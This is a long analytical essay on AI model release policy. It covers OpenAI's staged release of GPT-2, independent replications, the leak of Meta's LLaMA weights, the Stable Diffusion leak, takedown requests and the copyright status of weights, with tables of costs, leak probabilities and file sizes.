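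OpenAI found people discussing misuse, and a few who announced plans, but nobody sharing malicious code or using GPT-2 on a large scale. Most of them seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed the discussions to the press coverage in February, and they had died down by mid-May. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

This silence is stronger evidence if the monitors were likely to notice misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was initially a 30% chance that a certain kind of group was misusing the model. If the monitors had an 80% chance of noticing, hearing nothing lowers the chance of misuse to about 8%. If they had only a 5% chance of noticing, the chance of misuse falls only to 29%. Amateurs who boast on open forums are probably closer to the first case. Government-backed groups are closer to the second, and Solaiman and colleagues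 accepted that such groups had the most resources for misuse and were the hardest to observe. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI kept its monitoring methods secret, saying that its sources would become less reliable once people knew about them, so outsiders could not judge how much misuse it was likely to miss.

The 774-million-parameter model was also public for less than three months before OpenAI released the full one, which left little time to study its effects. Solaiman and colleagues had observed that people were slow to build such tools into larger operations. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

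How people use a weak model is also a limited guide to how they will use a stronger one. A spammer may ignore a model that needs too much supervision, then adopt a better one. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output became more reliable and coherent. The quiet months were therefore good evidence that few amateurs found the smaller models worth misusing, but weaker evidence about the full model.

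Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy work in 2019, later said that people who understand a technology may correctly foresee a risk but have "a poor record" of judging its timing, scale and severity (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). If he is right, a wait of a few months can easily end before the feared harm begins.

### One irreversible step after another

OpenAI could not take back a model it had published, so its only choice left after August was whether to release the full model as well.

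At each decision, a developer should ask how much harm the next model would add. But if it asks only this, it can accept more total harm than it would have agreed to at the start. For example, a developer might refuse any release that would add more than 10 units of harm. It would still approve four successive models that each add 8, for a total of 32, even though it would have refused the fourth if that model had been offered first.

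Something like this happened with the credibility scores. The full GPT-2 scored 0.19 points higher than the 774-million-parameter model, an increase OpenAI described as low. It scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter model, which had been the largest public version until August. OpenAI was right to use the smaller figure for its November decision, because the 774-million model would have stayed public even if OpenAI had withheld the full one. But OpenAI had created that baseline itself by releasing the 774-million model. A developer can correct for this by also comparing each model with what was available before the first release.

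Another safeguard would have been a stopping rule, meaning a result chosen in advance that would end or delay the process, such as a certain rise in credibility or a confirmed spam campaign that used the previous model. OpenAI had no numerical rule. In August it wrote that it planned to release the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change this. It did not say what kind of finding, or how much malicious use, would be enough. The closest it came to publishing a standard was its estimate that a practical detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. It never made this a condition of release, and it published the full model with a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text.

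OpenAI had good reasons not to set a fixed threshold. Nobody knew how much harm an extra half-point of credibility would cause, and the factors OpenAI was weighing had no common unit. A threshold chosen in February could have been badly wrong, leaving OpenAI to follow an arbitrary rule or break its word. But OpenAI could have named events instead of scores as its criteria, or said what evidence would make it wait another three months. Without such a commitment, outsiders could not tell whether the research was guiding the decision.

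### Rehearsal, or a foregone conclusion

Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them where none existed. By that standard the process worked, because OpenAI drafted an agreement that others could adapt, ran studies with outside institutions, and published what it had learned. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which counted OpenAI as a member, called it "a useful experiment" because it had made researchers discuss when and how to publish risky work. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staging had done little in this case because others could easily replicate the work, but that it offered later projects an alternative to immediate publication.

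GPT-2's staged release gave people practice with a procedure, but it didn't show that the procedure could stop a release, and there are reasons to doubt that it could have. By November other groups had published comparable models, so withholding the last GPT-2 model would have protected little. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of such models contributed to the decision to release it. OpenAI also said it wanted to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process", a reason unrelated to GPT-2's safety. Withholding the last model would have left that test case incomplete.

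Even so, the outcome was probably not fixed from the start. In May OpenAI only hoped that further research would give it the confidence to publish the larger models, and in August it said its plan to release the full model could change. If someone had used the 774-million-parameter model for a large and visible disinformation campaign in September, OpenAI would have found it very hard to publish a stronger one in November. The process may have allowed OpenAI to change course after a scandal, but not in response to the more ambiguous evidence that laboratory studies usually produce.

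In the earlier illustration, q was the chance that a developer would recognise a harmful model during the wait and then withhold it. The nine months of GPT-2's staged release did not test this. Estimating q would require seeing how the process handles models that really are harmful. OpenAI ran the process once, found no strong evidence of misuse, and released the model. One would expect that result if GPT-2 posed little danger and the process was sound, but also if the process would have let a dangerous model through.

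## How replication by others limits what withholding can do

### What the announcement gave away

Withholding a model's weights does not withhold the idea behind it. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a technical paper and samples of the model's writing, which together showed that scaling up the earlier GPT was enough to produce coherent prose. A laboratory thinking of spending tens of thousands of dollars on such a model now had good reason to expect similar results, instead of having to guess whether the money would be wasted.

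Nobody can take back that knowledge either, so the announcement was itself an irreversible release. OpenAI could have stayed silent and kept the idea to itself until someone else had it, but then it could not have warned the public about machine-written text or started a debate about publication. It also had little idea how long silence would have worked, since Solaiman and colleagues recall that before the announcement OpenAI was unsure whether or how quickly other laboratories would build and publish similar systems.

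OpenAI conceded in its first post on GPT-2 that others could reproduce the model, and claimed only that withholding it "limits the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this". It added that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so central to AI research that nobody could control work on them without slowing the whole field. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released a smaller version.

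### Who had a copy in 2019

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It did not name them or say how good their copies were. These conversations were awkward because they concerned unpublished proprietary systems and OpenAI often did not know whom to contact. Solaiman and colleagues write that they could not find out how most replication efforts were going. There may therefore have been more groups, and some of the copies may have been poor. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, later judged that several of the year's attempts had succeeded "in whole or in part".

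Even so, when OpenAI published its third model in August, nobody had publicly released one as large as the full GPT-2. Several groups that could have done so had held back:

- The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI kept the large versions of Grover from the public.
- Hugging Face released a chatbot based on GPT-2 but decided against releasing its large model.
- AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and pointed out that this was no larger than the models already public.

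Nvidia had meanwhile trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the full GPT-2.

OpenAI's example probably explains some of this restraint, since OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and the Grover team had explicitly adopted a similar approach. They could do so without thinking GPT-2 especially dangerous. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

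The restraint ended between August and November, when the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a language model that users could steer towards a chosen style, such as a news story or a product review. Salesforce had thought about the risks and still decided to publish. It released an analysis of the social implications of such models and was trying out a review process that grew out of the Partnership on AI's work on publication norms.

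### A student who changed his mind

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. He said he would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In a post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he wrote that he had taught himself machine learning in his spare time and had never worked with this type of model or with Google's specialised processors. The project took about 200 hours and cost 600 to 800 euros.

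That sum leaves out the main expense, the processors, which a Google research programme lent him for free and with few formalities. They included a cluster that he used for about a week and believed was more powerful than OpenAI's own. Copying GPT-2 was therefore easier for an individual than the price of the computing suggests, as long as a large company was willing to pay.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *the hacker learns to trust*, collects Leahy's account of what happened next. OpenAI got in touch almost immediately, and three of its staff talked with him for about an hour. He learned a good deal but still wasn't convinced that he should hold the model back. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, then made a different argument, that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model and that researchers needed to be in the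 habit of respecting one another's safety concerns by then. Leahy dropped his plan six days after announcing it, though he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

Leahy's copy turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. *Addendum*, his short follow-up, gives results he obtained with OpenAI's help. The results are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing evenly among 20 words. The table compares his results with the records OpenAI listed when it announced GPT-2.

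| Test | Record before GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 39.14 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 99 | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 46.54 | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On all three tests the copy did worse than the best models that existed before GPT-2. Leahy doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he had to guess at parts of the training procedure that the paper left out. He had also made mistakes in testing the result.

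Some readers on LessWrong therefore thought Leahy's decision to withhold the model was symbolic. One suggested that withholding a failed model was just the most flattering way out. Leahy replied, in effect, that the copy could still do some harm, because someone could start from it and reach a better model with less computing. He also believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them.

The post connects the episode with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each take the same step alone, the one who most underestimates the harm decides for everybody. Talking to one another is an obvious remedy, and it worked with Leahy, who had announced his plan in advance, published his reasons at length and asked to be proved wrong. But OpenAI could not talk to groups it had not found.

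Persuading one holder also achieves little when there are several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six groups each have a working copy and a 25% chance of publishing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one publishes is 82%. If somebody persuades one group never to publish, the chance is still 76%.

### OpenGPT-2

In August 2019, soon after OpenAI released its third GPT-2 model, a group at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy for anyone to download. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, attributes the copy to two master's students with no earlier experience of language modelling and puts the cost of training at about $50,000. That was the market value of the cloud computing, which Google supplied free. Slower methods would have cost less.

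The students had to replace OpenAI's training data and code as well as its weights. They collected the data using the Reddit-link rule in OpenAI's paper. The paper gave little detail on how OpenAI had cleaned the text, so they made up their own rules, removing duplicates, very short documents and pages that were not in English. They adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings. They reused the program that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI had published with the small models.

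Grover's developers and OpenAI were both withholding their largest models, but each had published work that made the copy easier to build. Borrowing Grover's settings probably spared the students some of the guesswork that had spoiled Leahy's attempt. A developer that wants to slow replication therefore has to consider, besides its own weights, the code and tools it publishes with the smaller models and what other groups have made available.

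Gokaslan and colleagues report perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They measured these themselves, after several failed attempts to reach GPT-2's developers about details of the evaluation. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that the Brown students had published "a similar model to GPT-2". The students also published their training data, so the next group to attempt a copy could skip assembling its own.

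Besides Cohen's argument that defenders needed large models, Cohen and Gokaslan also justified publishing by saying that others could do the same work. This reasoning works poorly as a general rule. Every group able to replicate a model can say that another group would have published it anyway, and if they all reason this way, the model becomes public sooner than if each had waited for another to go first.

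### What withholding delayed

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, and the public had no comparable model until August. Withholding the weights therefore delayed open access by about six months, which supports OpenAI's modest claim about the initial set of organisations. Continuing to withhold them until November achieved much less, because a spammer who wanted a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already download OpenGPT-2. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that successful replications had made the withholding moot. In its November announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August and that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release".

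Others copied the model in six months partly because OpenAI had withheld it, too. The Brown students wrote that they set out to copy the 1.5-billion-parameter model because OpenAI had not released it, and Leahy's plan was a public challenge to OpenAI's policy. If OpenAI had published the model, neither would have had much reason to spend months copying it. A well-publicised refusal to release a model can therefore raise the chance that someone else releases a copy first.

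### How quickly the barrier falls

Once a method is public, copying the result gets cheaper over time. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, has reproduced GPT-2 twice. In 2024 it took him 24 hours and $672 on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. In January 2026 it took him about three hours and $73, according to figures that Willison (2026) quotes.

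| Training run | Computing | Stated cost | Quality compared with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, original | 32 Google TPU v3 units, 168 hours | About $43,000 (Karpathy's estimate) | – |
| Leahy, 2019 | Google cluster, about a week | €600–800, without the cluster | Much worse |
| Gokaslan and Cohen, 2019 | Google cloud processors | About $50,000 | Similar perplexity on most datasets |
| Karpathy, 2024 | Eight H100s, 24 hours | $672 | Presented as a reproduction |
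| Karpathy, January 2026 | Eight H100s, 3.04 hours | $73 | Higher average over 22 tests |

For the 2026 run, "as good as GPT-2" means beating the original model's 0.2565 on CORE, a combined score over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Karpathy timed how long a new model needed to do this. The new model has a different design and different training text, so it matches GPT-2's general ability but may be better or worse at any particular task, such as writing fake news.

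Karpathy calculates that the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Cheaper hardware explains the smaller part of this. The price of an hour of computing fell by a factor of about 11, from about $256 for the original run to $24 for the 2026 one, while the number of hours fell by a factor of 55. Faster processors account for some of the reduction in hours, and better methods for the rest. By March 2026 the time was down to about two hours, and a change of training text accounted for most of the last hour saved.

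During OpenAI's nine-month wait, the barrier to copying GPT-2 was mostly knowledge and effort. The cost was falling 2.5-fold a year, so it only halved in that time, and $43,000 was already within reach of many companies and universities in 2019. The falling cost therefore does not explain why the wait ended when it did. Over several years, though, it changes who can make a copy. Even if OpenAI had never released GPT-2, a hobbyist could now build an equivalent for less than the price of a restaurant dinner for two.

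### LLaMA without the leak

Even if nobody had leaked LLaMA's weights, other groups could still have trained comparable models. They had better instructions than the people who imitated GPT-2, because Meta had published the model's design and the public sources of its training data.

Open equivalents of LLaMA arrived quickly. On 5 May 2023 MosaicML, an American start-up, released MPT-7B, which it said matched the smallest LLaMA and had cost about $200,000 to train. In late May the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, with 40 billion parameters. OpenLLaMA, a project by researchers at Berkeley to reproduce LLaMA under a licence that allowed commercial use, completed versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters in June. On 18 July Meta itself published Llama 2, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, for anyone who accepted its licence.

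The public had an openly released equivalent of the smallest LLaMA two months after the leak on 3 March, of the 13-billion-parameter version after three to four months, and of the largest after about four and a half. If these models would have appeared on the same dates without the leak, it brought open access forward by those intervals.

That condition is doubtful. None of the replicators needed the leaked file, since they trained their models from scratch, and OpenLLaMA relied on Meta's paper. But the leak gave thousands of programmers a capable small model that they could not lawfully use in a product, which must have increased demand for one that they could. It may also have made Meta more willing to publish Llama 2, since the company had already lost control of the first family. If the leak hastened these alternatives, it brought open access forward by more than two to five months, though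 there is no way to tell how much more.

### How long a wait can be useful

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by about four months. If an equivalent of a withheld model becomes public after a similar delay, the developer has only about four months to learn anything it wants to know before then.

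If an open equivalent of GPT-2 had appeared four months after the announcement, in June 2019, OpenAI would not yet have had any partner findings to act on. It began sharing the larger models with partners only after three months and reported their first results after six. With a four-month lag, a developer would need sharing agreements ready before the announcement. Its most urgent work would be anything that is only useful before others have the model, such as warning likely targets or preparing detectors.

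The estimate is an average over models, so the lag for any one of them could be shorter or longer. Open models might catch up sooner in writing persuasive text than in finding software flaws, and a developer worried about one dangerous ability needs to know the lag for that ability. The lag is also measured from when a closed model becomes known, so a developer that tests a model before announcing it gets some extra time, though a rival may already be working on the same idea.

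Even when the lag is short, few organisations can make a copy. The headline in Tom's Hardware puts the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at $100 million. If that cost fell as fast as GPT-2's has, it would take about eight years to reach the $50,000 of the Brown students' project. Until then, only governments and well-funded companies could train an equivalent. An open model that follows within months comes from one of those few organisations, which paid for the training and then chose to give away the weights. How long it is useful to withhold a frontier model therefore depends heavily on their release policies, and that period could quickly grow or shrink if two or three of them changed their minds.

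## How gated access to LLaMA failed

Other groups took about six months to undermine OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Meta lost control of LLaMA in about a week. Nobody had to train a new model, because Meta had already sent complete copies of LLaMA to people outside the company.

### Applying for the weights

To get LLaMA, a researcher filled in an online form. If Meta approved the request, it emailed a signed download link, a web address containing a code that authorised the download. Following the instructions Touvron and colleagues included with the code, the applicant pasted the link into a short script that downloaded the model. After that, the only remaining control was the model's non-commercial licence, which Meta said it had chosen "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

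Meta had used gated access before LLaMA. In May 2022 it announced OPT-175B, a language model the size of GPT-3, and offered the weights on request. By late July, according to Meta (2022), more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for access and 668 entities in 49 countries had received it. Meta gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. Staff checked each form by hand before sending a link.

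LLaMA attracted far more interest. When Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, it said that researchers had made more than 100,000 requests for the first model. It is not clear how many Meta approved. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked for that number and the selection criteria in their June letter (US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). The number relevant to the leak is smaller, since it includes only the copies Meta had sent out in the first week.

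Some evidence suggests that Meta screened applicants lightly. In *Discussion LLaMA leak and whistleblowing in pre-AGI era*, a LessWrong thread, one applicant said they had received the weights very quickly after writing "None" in the required field for related publications. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* mentions numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta gave access without asking much. These are anecdotes, and people whom Meta turned down or kept waiting may have been less inclined to post about it. But if Meta treated many applicants this way, getting access took little more than filling in a form.

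### How the model got out

The leak began on 4chan's technology board, in a long-running thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, a pseudonymous user posted a torrent of the smallest and largest versions there. The magazine dates the post a day earlier than most accounts, including CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, which put it on Friday, 3 March. Time zones don't explain the difference, because Thursday evening in India is still Thursday in Europe and America.

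Someone then opened a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's files, on Meta's code page for LLaMA. They suggested offering the torrent there to save bandwidth and linked to Meta's application form, apparently to mock it. A second pull request pointed to another set of weights.

Several researchers who had downloaded the leaked files told The Verge that the files were genuine (*Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*). One of them, Matthew Di Ferrante, had compared them with the official version and found that they matched.

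The fullest account of how the model spread comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher whom The Verge interviewed on 6 March. He published the transcript under his username, shawwn (2023). Presser had started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, when he found that one of the files already downloaded contained the link Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked, and he could download the models from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. At that speed, all four versions, about 236 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, take around 18 minutes.

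Presser told other people about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. About 90 minutes later, he had put a full copy on a cloud storage service that charged nothing for downloads. More than 140,000 people viewed his announcement, and he assumed thousands of them had downloaded the model. This account comes from Presser, who was pleased with his part in it, but The Verge also described him as having helped distribute the leaked files.

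Meta could disable the link because it led to Meta's servers, but the company could not take back the files Presser had already downloaded. For later Llama models, Meta issues links that expire after 24 hours or five downloads. An expiring link might have stopped Presser from downloading the files directly from Meta, but the torrent would still have worked.

### Who leaked it

Neither the leaker's identity nor the motive is public. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's source. Presser thought the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, because the torrent contained the kind of link that Meta sent to applicants. He expected that Meta could identify the person by checking that link against its records.

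Both were guesses about how Meta's system worked, though sensible ones. Even a perfect match would identify only the person Meta had sent the link to. That person could have forwarded it, applied under a false name or had their email hacked.

Analytics India Magazine reports that the leaked model contained an identifying code that Meta had added to catch leakers. The magazine gives no source and may have been describing the link that Presser found. If Di Ferrante's copy matched the official files exactly, Meta probably did not mark each recipient's weights differently. In that case, a more careful leaker could have removed the link and left nothing traceable in the torrent.

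Tracing might have deterred the leaker beforehand or allowed Meta to punish them afterwards. It could not have brought the model back.

### Meta's reply

In its first statement, which Vice quoted at length, Meta said it had shared LLaMA for research, as it had its earlier language models. It acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but believed its strategy "allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Those attempts had already succeeded, and anyone could download the model without applying. Meta also said it would continue its open research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023).

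Chris Meserole, who directed work on AI at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to find a better balance by giving researchers access while keeping the general public out. After the leak, he said, the model was "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar point with the example of Stanford researchers who had adapted LLaMA to follow instructions. They withheld the adapted weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, but someone planning a fraud would not have consulted the company.

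Meserole was right that, after the leak, gated access stopped only people who cared about the licence. But his description leaves out the many hobbyists and researchers who ignored the terms and took the leaked files without meaning any harm. The leak therefore brought some of the benefits of openness, though mainly to people willing to break the rules.

Meta's reply is easier to defend if the company believed that public access to LLaMA would do little damage, because it could then tolerate a leak in order to get the model to researchers. But in that case the gate was hardly needed to prevent misuse, which was Meta's stated purpose for the licence. The senators thought Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". One LessWrong commenter said LLaMA had leaked "by design", meaning that nobody could distribute a model that way without a leak, and another asked whether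 this meant the leak was a marketing stunt. There is no good evidence that Meta wanted the leak, and it began sending takedown requests within days.

Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, was more concerned about trust. She told The Verge that if people don't respect good-faith attempts to share technology, others will find it harder to release things. Honest applicants to the next gated model may face stricter checks, or get no access at all, because of what one person did with LLaMA.

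### A licence binds people, not files

A model file works the same whether or not the user has agreed to any terms, and someone who downloads it from a torrent may never have seen them.

Gated access therefore fails if even one recipient posts the weights online. Anyone can then download what the developer meant only for approved researchers, even if every other recipient keeps to the terms.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* calls gating downloadable models "unreliable as a technical mechanism" because researchers share things within their circles, where the developer cannot see it. It also says a gate is still a barrier to sharing. That is fair, since most people will not look for a leaked model while only a few researchers have it, but in LLaMA's case the barrier lasted about a week.

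The table uses the earlier formula for many holders to show how the chance of at least one leak grows with the number of copies, assuming recipients act independently. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for Meta or OpenAI.

| Recipients | Each has a 0.01% chance of leaking | Each has a 0.1% chance | Each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
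| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

If 1,000 recipients each have a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is 63%. With four such recipients, it is about 0.4%. To bring the risk for 1,000 recipients down to 5%, the developer would need people who each had only about a one in 20,000 chance of leaking. The developer probably could not use an application form to tell them apart from people with a one in 1,000 chance.

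The table also shows why the leak is weak evidence of how carefully Meta chose recipients. A hundred recipients at 1% and a thousand at 0.1% produce the same risk. Unless we know how many copies Meta had sent out by 3 March, we cannot tell whether it had approved a few unreliable people or many reliable ones. An approved applicant may also have shared the files with a laboratory, so the people who could leak them probably outnumbered those Meta had approved.

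### Stable Diffusion

Another gated model had leaked before LLaMA. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI was preparing to publish Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Researchers could apply for the weights, hosted by Hugging Face, in the first stage of the release, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. More than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, and the company promised a public release soon.

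*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered the model as a hosted service. They appeared on 4chan, where people used the model to make pornographic images of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the incident to 17 August. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, dates the public release to 22 August, so the weights probably leaked about five days early. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate", according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters (2022).

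Stability AI lost less than Meta because it was about to give the model away. It still lost the chance to postpone publication if the testers found a serious problem in the last few days. Meta had announced no plan to publish LLaMA, so the leak ended a restriction that Meta might have kept for much longer.

The formula counts only people who have the weights as holders, so Stability AI could add thousands of testers to its hosted service without raising the risk in the table. The files must have come from someone with access to a copy, perhaps an approved researcher or a staff member. None of these accounts identifies that person.

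### Why GPT-2 did not leak

OpenAI began sharing its unpublished GPT-2 models with partners in May 2019, and the full model is not known to have leaked in the six months before OpenAI published it.

| Model | Who could get the weights before public release | Terms or checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | At most four partner institutions | Negotiated agreements | No known leak |
| OPT-175B, 2022 | 668 approved entities by late July | Non-commercial licence, each request checked by hand | Had not leaked when LLaMA did, according to a LessWrong commenter |
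| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Approved researchers, number unknown | Application | Leaked about five days early |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved applicants, number unknown | Non-commercial licence, case-by-case approval | Leaked in about a week |

The small number of partners could by itself explain why GPT-2's weights didn't leak. Some partners only drew samples through an interface, so fewer than four institutions may have held the weights. Suppose all four did, and ten people at each could have copied the files. If each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of any leak was only about 4%. Even if each institution had a 10% chance of leaking, the model would have stayed private about two times in three.

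OpenAI's terms were also stricter than a standard research licence and included unlimited liability for the partners, and a leak could have damaged the reputation of a university that OpenAI had publicly named. These risks may well have made each partner more careful, but nobody can measure the effect from four partners who would probably not have leaked the model anyway. OpenAI could hardly have negotiated such strict terms with hundreds of applicants.

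The evidence about demand for the models is mixed. Some people wanted the full GPT-2 enough to spend months copying it. Others could make do with the smaller versions, and from August they could download OpenGPT-2. LLaMA already had interested users in the chatbot thread. At first its smallest version needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, Analytics India Magazine reports, but over the weekend after the leak people got it running on a single consumer graphics card.

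OPT-175B offers a little evidence about the role of demand, because Meta sent it to hundreds of recipients by a similar method and nobody leaked it. The model takes up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and Presser said that models of this size usually needed eight expensive data-centre processors. Few of the people in a chatbot thread could have used a stolen copy, which may be why it didn't leak, but Meta also seems to have screened its applicants more strictly. Chance could also explain it. If each of 668 recipients had a 0.1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of a leak would be about 49%, so about half of such releases would not leak.

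OpenAI probably needed much less luck than Meta to prevent a leak. The most convincing explanation for why GPT-2 stayed private is that OpenAI shared few copies, which made a leak unlikely under a wide range of assumptions about how trustworthy its partners were. Meta could not have done the same with LLaMA without defeating the purpose of the release. It wanted researchers around the world to have the weights, and restricting access as tightly as OpenAI did would have excluded nearly all of them.

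## Takedowns, surviving copies and adapted versions

Meta began trying to remove the leaked copies of LLaMA on 6 March 2023, three days after the torrent appeared. It could remove only copies stored by hosting companies that would respond to a legal request.

### The requests to Hugging Face and GitHub

Users had uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, and Meta asked the company to remove them. Meta also objected to at least one Space, a small web application that lets visitors try a model in their browser. In the staff notice about that Space, osanseviero asked its owner and Meta to comment publicly, "for accountability and transparency", and linked to a discussion about a copy of the model. Hugging Face complied with Meta's requests, and a user soon replied that the link was dead. Vice reported that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, warned users not to upload the weights.

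Two weeks later, in a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove llama-dl, a project under Shawn Presser's username, shawwn. The project offered a script that downloaded LLaMA from a copy stored elsewhere. The notice objected to "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of Meta's property, which was broad enough to cover the script. OpSec Online, a firm that sends such notices for its clients, acted for Meta.

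Other users had made copies of the project, which GitHub calls forks. Under the policy in GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, the company disables forks only if the notice explicitly includes them. Meta's agent wrote that it had reviewed a "representative number" of forks and believed that all or most of them infringed too. On 21 March GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, including the original.

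Both companies did what Meta asked fairly quickly. But the 403 items GitHub removed were scripts for downloading the model, and deleting them did not affect the model files.

A takedown request also needs a recipient, and the torrent had none because no company held the files. Meta could have asked websites to remove links to the torrent, but a torrent link is a short string of characters that anyone can paste into a message. It could have tried to identify downloaders by their internet addresses and pursue them individually, but that is slow and expensive, and it doesn't work against someone who has disconnected. Meta could not even locate the copies on private disks.

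### Whether copyright covers weights

Meta based both sets of requests on copyright, but it is not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. This matters because Meta's licence bound only the applicants who had accepted it, whereas copyright, if it applies, binds everybody.

In its notice to GitHub, Meta identified its property in one line as LLaMA, with a link to the February announcement. It did not explain why the weights were protected by copyright, and the law did not require it to. Meta sent the notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that governs copyright complaints to online services. A service that promptly removes the material is generally protected from liability for what its users posted, and a user who disagrees can file a formal objection. Services therefore have a strong reason to remove material first and leave the argument to others.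 GitHub tells readers of its public archive that a notice there means only that GitHub received it, not that the content was unlawful. Compliance by Hugging Face and GitHub is therefore poor evidence that Meta's claim was valid.

The argument against copyright in the weights starts from the requirement that a work be original human expression. A program calculated the 6.7 billion numbers in the smallest LLaMA from text written mostly by other people, to make the next word easier to predict. Nobody at Meta chose any of them. The cost of the calculation does not help Meta, because the US Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about telephone listings, that effort alone does not earn copyright. The numbers are also arguably purely functional, like the settings of a machine.

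One argument for copyright in LLaMA's weights is that Meta's staff chose the training texts, their proportions, and how to design and train the model, and copyright can protect a creative selection. Copyright does protect compiled programs, which are files of numbers that a compiler generates automatically from a programmer's code. The parallel is imperfect, because a compiled program preserves what the programmer wrote, whereas the weights preserve very little that Meta's staff wrote.

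The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open various models are, lists the copyright status of the first LLaMA's weights as "unclear".

A ruling in Meta's favour would have strengthened its hand against companies and websites, but not against people it could not find.

### Smaller files

While Meta was sending takedown requests, programmers were making LLaMA easier to run. The main obstacle was memory, because a computer has to hold all the weights at once to generate text at a reasonable speed.

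At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 65 billion weights needs about 130 gigabytes and one with 7 billion needs about 14. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program divides the weights into small groups, stores one number for the scale of each group, and rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 steps. If the steps are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The model loses some accuracy, but the larger model now needs about 33 gigabytes and the smaller one about 3.5.

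The table compares this arithmetic with the file sizes in the documentation for llama.cpp, a program for running such models. The documentation is the copy distributed with Debian, a free operating system.

| Version | 16 bits, calculated | 16 bits, actual | 4 bits, calculated | 4 bits, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 13 GB | 3.5 GB | 3.9 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 24 GB | 6.5 GB | 7.8 GB |
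| 33 billion | 66 GB | 60 GB | 16.5 GB | 19.5 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 120 GB | 33 GB | 38.5 GB |

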